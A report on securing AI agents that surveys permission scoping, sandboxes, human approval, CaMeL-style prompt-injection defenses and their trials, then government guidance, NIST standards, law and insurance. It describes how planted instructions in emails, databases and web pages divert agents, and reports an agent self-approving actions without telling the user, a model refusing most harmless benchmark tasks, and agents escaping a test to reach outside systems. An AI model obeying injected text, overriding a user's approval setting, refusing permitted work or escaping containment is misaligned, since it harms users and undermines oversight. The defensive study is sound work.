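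A token that expires after ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have, however it reasons. The case for short-lived credentials rests more on this kind of reasoning than on trials. They also have a drawback, because the agent needs a new token for each task, and the system that issues them needs its own longer-lasting credential, which somebody has to protect.

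### MiniScope

The office manager is unlikely to know which permissions a task needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that works this out for her. It sits between the agent and the user's services:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to learn which permissions allow which calls (requests such as "list events").
2. It arranges the permissions in a hierarchy, in which one permission ranks above another if it allows all the same calls and more.
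3. The agent submits its plan as a set of calls.
4. A solver finds the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that she has not already granted.
5. MiniScope checks every call against the approved permissions and adds the user's real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them.

In step 4, the solver minimises

Σ cost(v) · x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if the set includes permission v and 0 if it does not, and cost(v) is the number of different calls that v allows. The set must include at least one suitable permission for every call in the plan. Suppose a task has to list events and look up a calendar's name. A single permission for both might allow 12 calls, while two separate permissions might allow three and two. The separate permissions cost 5 in total, so the solver chooses them. Choosing by hand is harder than it looks, because 24 of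 Google Calendar's 37 calls can run under more than one permission.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with AI-generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. It made tasks take 1% to 6% longer. They also used the solver to check nine connectors that link ChatGPT or Claude to other services, and found that six requested more permissions than they needed. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector offered only read functions, but its permissions covered 12 API calls when it needed only five, and they allowed it to change and delete events.

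MiniScope does not stop an agent from misusing a permission that the user has approved. If the office manager lets her agent send email, it can send email to anyone. The solver also counts the calls a permission allows, not the harm they could do, so it would choose a permission that allows one dangerous call over one that allows three harmless ones. It also treats earlier approvals as fixed, so if she once granted a broad permission permanently, it stays in place until she removes it.

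The smallest set of permissions for a task may also not be unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a case in Microsoft's services where either of two permissions is enough for a task, neither includes the other, and Microsoft gives both the same privilege rating. A solver can pick one by a fixed rule, but the user might have preferred the other.

### Sandboxes

Permissions limit what an agent can do in connected systems, while a sandbox limits what it can do on the computer where it runs. In the attack tests by Pirch and colleagues, NemoClaw's container blocked five of the 16 attacks that had worked when OpenClaw ran without it. Four of those five targeted protected files, settings and credentials.

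The other eleven attacks still worked. Many of them used things the agent was allowed to access inside the container, such as what another user had told it. Small mistakes also let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and read NemoClaw's standing instructions, even though both run with a sandbox. Pirch and colleagues conclude that agents also need separate contexts for different users, narrow permissions and logs that an attacker cannot alter.

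A sandbox makes an agent less useful when a task needs files or programs outside it. The owner can give the agent access to them, but an attacker who tricks the agent can then reach them too. Compatibility is another obstacle. Nanobot's sandbox works only on Linux, and its developers leave it off by default so that the software runs the same way on Linux, Windows and macOS. How much expertise users need depends almost entirely on the product. Installing NemoClaw also sets up a sandbox, while OpenClaw's users have to turn one on and find out which tools it covers.

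### Human approval

Agents can ask for approval before every tool call, only before risky ones, once when the user connects a service, or never. Approval before every call needs no configuration, and it gives a person the chance to stop an attack that no software detected. But the person has to understand each request and keep paying attention, which gets harder as the number of requests grows, a problem security researchers call approval fatigue.

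*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This is close to the 97% that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, but Anthropic may also be the vendor behind the first figure. A better test of whether people pay attention would mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many of the harmful ones people refuse.

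The direct evidence of fatigue comes from outside AI. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites studies of privacy settings in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted too much. Experts are susceptible too. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) mentions that the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

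One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope by simulating three months of Gmail requests with four types of user. It needed confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the user. A simulated user given security-conscious instructions had to confirm a quarter as often as with a system that asked separately about every type of call. Simulated users do not get tired, so the test measures how many questions people would face, not how well they would answer them. The user who always chose "always allow" soon faced no more questions, but only because the agent already had every permission it had asked for.

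Another remedy is to make checks stricter as the risk rises. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) propose allowing low-risk reading after a basic check, asking for quick confirmation of changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger proof of identity before payments or outgoing email. The kitchen firm's agent could then read the calendar without interrupting anyone, but the office manager would have to approve every payment. The paper does not test this scheme, and someone would still have to assign each action to a risk level.

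### AI filters and reviewers

A filter is a model that checks outside text and removes anything that looks like an instruction. A reviewer is a model that checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks suspicious ones. The owner has to do very little to use either, and may not know they are there.

Willison objects that AI filters can miss attacks, and that "in application security 99% is a failing grade" because attackers look for the remaining 1%. That seems too harsh when a filter is one protection among several. If a filter misses 1% of hostile emails and the model obeys 0.5% of those it sees, one in 20,000 succeeds, provided the filter and the model fail independently. His objection is stronger when an attacker writes each message to fool both.

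Much of the testing uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks, such as sending messages and paying bills, while exposed to planted instructions meant to divert them. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) uses AgentDojo to compare a simple filter with CaMeL, a more elaborate design described below. The filter achieved similar or better security while processing far less input text. However, the agent ran on a 2024 model, and the benchmark's prepared attacks may be easier to filter than attacks by someone who has studied the filter.

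### The Rule of Two

An owner can also arrange an agent's access so that a successful prompt injection cannot do the worst damage. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's lethal trifecta by adding changes to data and systems. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
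- **C:** it changes something or communicates with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the agent should work only under supervision, such as by a person who approves its actions. A new session starts with an empty context, so the model no longer has instructions from an earlier email in its input.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that has all three properties. Its developers could let it read only messages from trusted senders, which removes A. They could give it a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or they could limit C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft before it is sent. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by doing research on the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

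The kitchen firm's first agent would have broken the rule, although its job sounded harmless, because it read outsiders' emails, had access to a private mailbox, and saved files. The office manager could fix this by restricting it to adding new files to one folder and messaging only her. She would need to answer three plain questions about her agent, which is far easier than choosing scopes. But she could easily get an answer wrong, for example by not realising that an agent that loads web pages can also send data out.

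Meta presents the rule with invented examples and reports no trial of it. The logic is sound for the attacks it covers, because an attacker cannot steal private data through an agent that cannot access it. Meta warns that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that it can fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to let an agent use untrusted data without that data determining its actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two models. One model plans and uses tools but never receives outside text, and the other reads outside text but has no tools. But if the reading model has to find an address in an email, an attacker can still make it return the wrong address, and the planning model will use it.

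CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each piece of data came from. The steps below adapt an example from Willison:

1. The office manager asks her agent to find a supplier's address in her last email and send the supplier a reminder about tomorrow's delivery.
2. The privileged model, which sees only her request and a description of the tools, writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
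3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
4. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
5. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the office manager already trusts the address, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask her first.

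Text hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email. The hidden text can still change the address, but the policy should catch that. The labels, called capabilities in CaMeL, can also record who may read a piece of data.

CaMeL's drawback is that the agent has to plan before it has read any data. If the email says the delivery has moved to Friday, an ordinary agent could drop the reminder and update the calendar, but CaMeL can do so only if its program already covered that case. Somebody also has to write and maintain the security policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is "deeply nervous" about any design that requires ordinary users to think about them.

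### What trials of CaMeL found

CaMeL blocks attacks very well, but reports of how many tasks it completes vary widely. Tallam and Miller say it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks in the original evaluation. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes a later run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own design, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 (61%) and let few attacks through.

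*MetaPermit* (2026) explains part of the loss. In 5,581 of its attacked test runs, CaMeL blocked the attack but failed to finish the user's task. In 84% of those runs, the agent made at most two tool calls and then stopped, typically after looking something up. An agent that stops this early avoids many attacks because it does so little. The model in that test, MiniMax-M2.7, sometimes wrote its tool calls in a form that the benchmark could not run, so the agent would probably have completed more tasks if the model and software had been better matched.

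The policies CaMeL depends on also reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With the policies on, it blocked every attack but completed about half as many tasks as it did with them off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one of the models. Splitting the agent between two models is therefore not enough to stop an attacker who only needs to change a payment detail.

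### What later work changed

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. CaMeL updates a value's label when the program changes the value. But if a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged value also reveals something about the secret, and it is still labeled public. Their alternative closes such gaps, as they showed with a computer-checked proof. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

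In both of those runs, the agent's plan had marked a file as trusted so that the agent could follow the instructions in it, and an attacker had replaced the contents with a false payment request. Tracking where data came from cannot solve this. If the office manager tells her agent to pay invoices as written, it will pay a false one unless she or some other safeguard catches it.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) points out that CaMeL judges one tool call at a time, and adds policy rules about sequences of calls. Such a rule could, for instance, forbid a second payment for the same invoice, even though each payment looks acceptable alone.

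CaMeL's guarantee also fails when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) linked three agents that each ran CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent obtained job applicants' details from a database agent and asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent copied the summary into its request, but the label marking that text as untrusted was not passed on with it. The notification agent therefore treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

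One proposed defense sends instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. Its developers tested it with five models, each on 949 attacked tasks.

| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| CaMeL with instructions and data sent separately | 0.0% |

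Results varied widely between models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to test GPT-5.5. CaMeL tended to reduce usefulness less for more capable models, which are better at planning ahead, so the design may become more practical as models improve. Fable 5 complicated the measurement by refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test.

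Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally check the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote out in advance what to do for each screen the agent might meet. The plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add steps but could influence which of the planned steps the agent took. For example, a fake cookie notice could lead the agent to a malicious website, because closing cookie notices was part of the plan.

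A deployer might need little expertise to use CaMeL if a platform supplied the design and sensible policies. Otherwise, the deployer would need developers who can build the interpreter and write a policy for every tool, which the kitchen firm could not do alone.

### What 21 permission systems and five products offer

Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users decide what an agent may do. Twelve aimed to require little effort from users. Eleven had formal rules, which are precise enough for mathematical analysis. Twelve had deterministic enforcement, meaning that ordinary code or the user, rather than an AI model, decides whether an action is allowed. No system fully combined all three properties.

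Low effort was the hardest property to combine with the others. Of the twelve low-effort systems, five also had deterministic enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. MiniScope, for example, has a formal solver and deterministic checks, but relies on the user to answer questions. None of the 21 systems reviewed came with a proof that its enforcement worked correctly. Such a proof is possible, since Garby and colleagues' interpreter, which was not in the review, has one.

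Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The products tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could barely see or control:

| Product | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked for approval of every action covered by a permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and accessed Gmail without asking |
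| Claude | Sometimes approved actions itself under the setting "Needs approval", without telling the user |
| Claude Cowork | Offered no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder within the app |
| Codex | Had a visible switch for AI review, off by default, but it covered all tools or none |

Claude's setting is the most worrying for someone without expertise. An office manager who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect Claude to ask her, but in the test it created an email draft without asking. She could not know whether she or an AI reviewer was making the decision, which is a problem even though a draft does little harm and an AI reviewer may well make better decisions than a tired person. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner could judge the products only from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since.

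The products did better than the research systems at letting users change permissions later. Most of the products allowed it, but only six of the 21 research systems clearly did.

### Train deployers or build security into platforms

These results are relevant to a wider disagreement about who should close the gap. One view is that those who deploy agents need to learn to secure them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) is written for security teams and includes a checklist for chief information security officers. It tells them to verify whom an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted bounds, because a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised.

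The other view is that deployers should not need this knowledge. Pirch and colleagues argue that "security should not depend on user expertise", because average users cannot be expected to understand what stricter settings do. Li and colleagues likewise treat the insecurity of agents like OpenClaw as a software engineering problem, which makes developers responsible for it.

Training has one clear advantage because only the deployer knows what the agent is for. Michael and Roesner give the example of a platform that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency, and it would still be too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport. Platform developers also make mistakes, as the failed safeguards in IBM's tests showed, and one mistake affects every customer.

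Even so, the evidence favours having platforms, rather than users, provide most protections. The engineers in Bappy and colleagues' study knew about risks but did not ask for secure code, and some of Zheng and colleagues' volunteers left repairs unfinished even with a tool to guide them. NemoClaw's container blocked attacks without users having to learn anything about containers. Defaults can also weaken security. Users of ChatGPT's calendar connector gave it the right to delete events, however well they understood permissions.

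This evidence is indirect. A proper comparison would train one group of owners, give another group safer defaults, and then attack both groups' agents. Until someone does this, it probably makes most sense for platforms to handle scopes, tokens and sandboxes, and for owners to decide what the agent is for and which losses they could not accept. The kitchen firm's office manager knows that a leaked customer list would be worse than a missed invoice, but she can't configure the agent to reflect that.

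### Whether AI can secure agents

An AI agent might do that translation for her, and some of the 2026 evidence is encouraging. Zheng and colleagues' scanning skill found risky settings in OpenClaw, and Pandey and colleagues used a language model to review thousands of other skills. In both cases, though, people chose what the AI should look for.

AI has done less well at choosing permissions. A benchmark cited in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* tested 11 agents on 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have been enough, and six agents chose a more powerful one over 30% of the time. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to find the smallest set of permissions for a plan, the best commercial models of 2025 matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases, and open-weight models in 20–34%. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly small, since its choices allowed 3–12% more calls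 than necessary on average. Newer models would probably do better. But MiniScope's solver makes no such errors by its own measure and costs almost nothing, while asking GPT-5 added about six cents per request for complex tasks.

This suggests using AI for the parts that need judgement and ordinary software for the rest. A model is good at working out that "summarise today's meetings" requires reading a calendar. A solver can then choose the permission, and the calendar service can enforce it. *MetaPermit* describes a related design, in which a model infers properties and access rules use them.

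An AI that secures agents also creates a risk, because it needs permission to change security settings. If it reads hostile text while changing them, an attacker could make it loosen them. It would be safer to let the AI tighten settings by itself but require the owner's approval to loosen them. The owner would then have one kind of approval to consider instead of dozens, but would still need to understand what they were approving.

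### The measures compared

The table runs from the measures that demand least of a deployer to those that demand most, assuming the products available in 2026.

| Measure | Expertise the deployer needs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI filters and reviewers | Almost none | Moderate: good results against prepared attacks, less certain against attackers who adapt |
| Sandbox built into the product | Little | Moderate: direct attacks on four agents, with most attacks on protected files blocked |
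| Permissions computed by software, as in MiniScope | Little, but she has to answer its questions | Moderate: real applications, but artificial requests and simulated users |
| AI that chooses settings | Little, unless she has to check its work | Mixed: useful for finding problems, less reliable at choosing permissions |
| Human approval | Little to start, but she must understand each request | Weak: high approval rates, and studies of fatigue from outside AI |
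| Rule of Two | Some: she must know what each connection allows | Weak: sound logic, but no trial |
| Short-lived credentials | Some, unless the service issues them automatically | Weak: mostly reasoning |
| Sandbox or permissions set up by hand | Considerable | Moderate when set up correctly, but owners often leave the work unfinished |
| CaMeL and its successors | Very high, unless a platform supplies the design and policies | Strong for blocking attacks on benchmarks, mixed for usefulness |

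## Guidance, standards, law and market pressure

Platforms may be better placed than owners to secure agents, but they still need a reason to do it, which governments, insurers and large customers can provide. By December 2026, governments had published a lot of advice about agents, but most of the binding rules that affected agents came from general laws on software, products or personal data.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

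The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1, 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five categories. The table pairs each category with a recommendation that addresses it.

| Risk category | What can go wrong | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | Issue credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them |
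| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up insecurely, for example by checking permissions only once | Check every request while the agent runs |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an outsider manipulates it | Require a person's approval for high-impact actions |
| Structural | A fault spreads between connected agents and tools | Allow only approved tools, in approved versions |
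| Accountability | Nobody can work out which agent or decision caused a result | Log tool use in a form that people can read |

The structural category is the least familiar from ordinary software. The agencies give an example in which fixing any one agent would leave most of the problem in place. A small flaw in coordination makes a group of agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back to the group.

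The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They want organisations to deploy agents gradually, adding access and autonomy as tests go well and withdrawing both after failures. Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a register of these identities, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any unregistered agent.

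The agencies also concede that security tools for agents have gaps and the relevant standards are immature. Until that changes, they advise organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

### How the advice compares with use

The same document opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they "support mission-critical capabilities". Many of its recommendations are for high-stakes actions, for example that both a person and several other agents should approve them. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little use for these recommendations, so the agencies seem to have expected many organisations to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

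In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed managing email and shopping among the things agents already did, and both involve sensitive data or money. In the October survey of IT and security decision-makers, about three in ten firms would let an agent change a live system without anyone checking. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years. Only 13% of organisations had adequate governance for their agents, by their own assessment. Neither figure suggests that companies are waiting for standards to mature.

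The case for restraint is strongest where a loss is hard to reverse. A firm can restore deleted files from a backup, but it cannot take back a customer list that someone has copied. The agencies add that current tests of agents can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so an organisation cannot easily show that an agent is safe enough for a sensitive job. If customers would bear much of the loss, the firm's willingness to take the risk is a poor guide to whether it should.

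Restraint has two drawbacks. The first is that organisations lose the work agents would have done, including work on security. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, because agents could greatly strengthen their defences. It advised them to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". This is easier to follow than the May advice, which does not specify when a sensitive task would become acceptable.

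The second drawback is that people may use agents anyway and hide them. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, held with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking, and AWS concludes that policy is then "pushing it underground". AWS sells AI services and would benefit from faster approval, but in Okta's survey of office workers, over half of those who used unapproved tools also blamed slow or difficult approval.

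Banning agents can reduce serious incidents even if staff keep using some of them secretly. Suppose a company has 100 agents supervised by its security team, each with a 2% chance of a serious incident per year, so it expects two incidents a year. If it bans agents and staff secretly keep 30, the ban still reduces expected incidents unless each hidden agent's annual risk is above about 6.7%. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, and the calculation leaves out the value of the 70 agents that staff gave up.

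A company can reduce both costs by approving simple cases quickly. According to Markovic, the chief data officer at the Brazilian bank Bradesco built a decision tree based on whether a project uses personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk level and the controls it needs. A team with a harmless project can therefore learn what it must do without waiting for a committee.

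### NIST's work on agent standards

The Directorate's advice to give each agent its own identity raises practical questions, such as who issues the identity and how another company's system should check it. In the United States, much of the work on these questions falls to NIST, which writes technical standards and guidelines that are voluntary for most companies. NIST began three efforts in early 2026.

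On January 8, NIST (2026) asked the public how to measure and improve agent security, citing hijacking and hidden backdoors among the risks. In February, it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asking how agents differ from other software and how a company should identify them. On February 17, it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*).

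NIST's emphasis differs from the joint guidance's, although two other US agencies helped write that guidance. NIST worries that a lack of confidence in agents will lead to "stunted adoption", and it wants standards so that more people can use agents safely. The two positions conflict only until those standards exist, while organisations have to decide what to do without them.

Several publications followed in 2026:

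- **May 18:** Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, summarised the replies to the January request. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns hold back adoption, and that established security practices still matter but need adapting.
- **August:** NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post, described common mistakes in giving agents access.
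- **September 15:** NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens. These cover tokens in general.
- **October 20:** Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, reported ten voluntary practices from NIST and two other agencies for handling incidents.
- **October 27:** Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the blog series.
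- **November 2:** NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which a September executive order told federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence".)
- **November 9:** NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, with comments open until December 18.

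These include useful advice but no finished standard for securing agents. NIST was still seeking comments for the identity project in mid-November, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It had released a summary of the replies to its concept paper and was using those replies to decide what the project should cover.

Another project has moved even more slowly. In 2025, NIST proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that NIST planned a public draft of the first version in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. In January 2026, NIST released a discussion outline, but it covered predictive AI, not agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists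 the next update on October 20, when NIST announced the project's new name.

Agents changed a great deal in the same period. NIST took a little over four months to ask its January questions and summarise the answers, about as long as OpenClaw took to collect 250,000 stars on GitHub. METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would have grown roughly sixfold in the more than nine months between the identity concept paper and mid-November.

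Part of the delay comes from consultation, which also makes it more likely that companies will adopt the result. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft, in their replies, both thought existing federal definitions of a security incident did not fit an agent that causes harm while acting within its authority. Princeton's submission argued that agents in critical infrastructure need to be 99.9% to 99.999% reliable, far above the 50% success rate used in METR's time horizons.

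Finished standards would solve only part of the problem, because people often ignore the ones they already have. NIST found early users of agents "prioritizing feature development and immediate value over security", in ways that security staff have warned about for decades. People share their passwords with agents, use keys that never expire, and approve requests without reading them. Companies can already use common standards such as OAuth to give agents short-lived, narrow access. NIST considers consumers a harder case, because a service often can't tell an agent from the person whose password it uses, and work on separate credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage. NIST concludes that the "secure path" will also have to be the "easy path".

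The kitchen firm is closer to the consumer case. The office manager could follow the Directorate's advice on identity only if her mail service let her create a separate account for the agent and her agent software could use that account.

### What the law requires

Few binding rules mention agents, but several cover them as software, products or systems that use personal data. The table includes one voluntary framework from Asia and one American bill for comparison.

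| Measure | Status | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Providers must make systems resistant to outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee them and keep logs for at least six months |
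| EU Cyber Resilience Act | In force since December 2024, with reporting duties from September 2026 and most others from December 2027 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Secure default settings, security updates, and a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law | Manufacturers, including software companies | Compensation for individuals whom a defective product harms. Weak cybersecurity can count as a defect |
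| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Voluntary, published in January 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Limits on each agent's access, named people who are accountable for it, technical controls, and information and training for users |
| AI LEAD Act (United States) | Bill that two senators introduced in September 2025 | Mainly developers, but also deployers who substantially modify a system | Would let people sue over defective design or missing warnings |

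The AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, so an agent that files invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk rules however much access it had. If the kitchen firm used the same agent to rank job applicants, those rules could apply. The Act therefore does little about agents that have excessive permissions but are used for routine tasks, as many in this field are.

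The Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem more directly, because it makes secure default settings a legal duty. A company that sold an agent with its sandbox turned off might have to justify that choice. However, the Act mostly exempts non-commercial free software, and it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects than on manufacturers. OpenClaw's developers may therefore have much lighter duties than a company that sells a finished agent, even though OpenClaw's users need at least as much help.

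Singapore's framework and the joint guidance give similar advice, but Singapore's is meant for anyone deploying agents and does not limit agents to low-risk tasks. China issued a policy on agents a week after the joint guidance. Crowell & Moring describes the policy as setting safety principles while promoting rapid adoption, as part of a national plan to bring AI into 90% of key industries by 2030.

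### Who bears the duty

Four parties can affect how secure an agent is. The model's developer trains the model to resist manipulation, and the platform company that builds the agent chooses its default settings. The deployer connects the agent to mail and files, and the user gives it instructions. In a small firm, the deployer and the user may be the same person.

At present, the deployer has the clearest duty towards the people whose data an agent handles. If the kitchen firm were in the EU, data protection law would already require it to protect customers' details with appropriate measures and to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. These duties would apply whether a leak came from an agent or a stolen laptop, and even if the firm's office manager didn't understand token scopes.

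Making the deployer responsible addresses the incentive problem, because the firm then bears some of the loss it would otherwise pass to customers. It does much less to address the firm's lack of expertise, and it puts no pressure on the platform's developers, who are better able to protect the agent. Sharing the duty with manufacturers, as the Cyber Resilience Act does, also puts it on those who can turn on a sandbox for every user.

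The Product Liability Directive adds some pressure, but it wouldn't help the kitchen firm much. Only individuals can claim under it, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes. The firm would have to rely on its contract with the supplier to recover its own losses. An individual who runs OpenClaw at home has few legal duties, since European data protection law exempts purely personal activities.

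Responsibility for incidents remains unsettled. The future work NIST listed after its May workshop includes clarifying the duties of model developers, deployers and users. Under the joint guidance, each organisation should define legal accountability for its agents in its own policies. Such policies can settle who is responsible inside a company but cannot bind a supplier or an injured customer.

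### Insurers and large buyers

A large customer can demand security that a small one could not negotiate, and the US government is the best-documented example. A clause proposed for AI purchases by the General Services Administration would require contractors to preserve logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after an incident involving government data, according to Crowell & Moring. The Department of Defense also plans mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys, and Congress wants these to draw on existing security documents as much as possible.

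Keeping logs for 90 days, as the proposed clause would require, helps investigators only if the agent recorded what it read and did. Otherwise, a contractor could preserve everything it had and still be unable to explain an agent's decision.

Buyers' demands can also give voluntary standards some force. Pillsbury, another law firm, notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding, but its frameworks often shape procurement and regulators' expectations, especially in finance. If large banks insisted on short-lived credentials, a platform might build them for every customer, and the kitchen firm would benefit without having to ask. But the platform could instead offer them only on its most expensive plan.

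Insurers can charge more for a badly secured agent, require particular controls or refuse to cover it. Some have moved towards refusal. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk that exclude harm linked to generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves more of the loss with the policyholder, which could encourage care, but it gives no guidance on what to change. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures agents, more helpfully links its cover to an audit against a published standard.

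Insurance for AI agents is hard to price because insurers, like the firms in Gordon and Loeb's model, have no reliable estimate of how likely a breach is or how much it would cost. An insurer could ask whether an agent runs in a sandbox, but it would have little data for deciding how large a discount to give if it does.

### Whether such measures change behaviour

The joint guidance recommends dozens of practices but gives no figures on how many organisations follow them or how many incidents they prevent. NIST's publications on agents are too recent to have a measurable effect, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act do not yet apply. None of these measures comes with an evaluation of its effect on agent security, so the evidence has to come from older rules.

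Laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches are a useful precedent because US states adopted them at different times, which helps researchers estimate their effect. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing and reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

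That effect is real but small, and it doesn't prove that companies improved their security. Some of the fall may have come from customers freezing their credit after a warning. The laws also applied to breaches that a company knew about, but the kitchen firm might never notice that its agent had leaked anything. A disclosure law for agents might therefore achieve less unless platforms also had to keep usable logs.

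Anderson's cash machine example suggests that liability has a larger effect, but it is weaker evidence because it does not control for other differences between the countries.

A rule for agents might look more like the bans on default passwords. Many connected devices used to leave the factory with the same password, which let attackers take over large numbers of them. California required manufacturers to stop this from 2020, and the United Kingdom followed in April 2024. Under the British rules, each device must have its own password or let the owner set one. The owner needs no expertise, and an inspector can check compliance by examining a new device.

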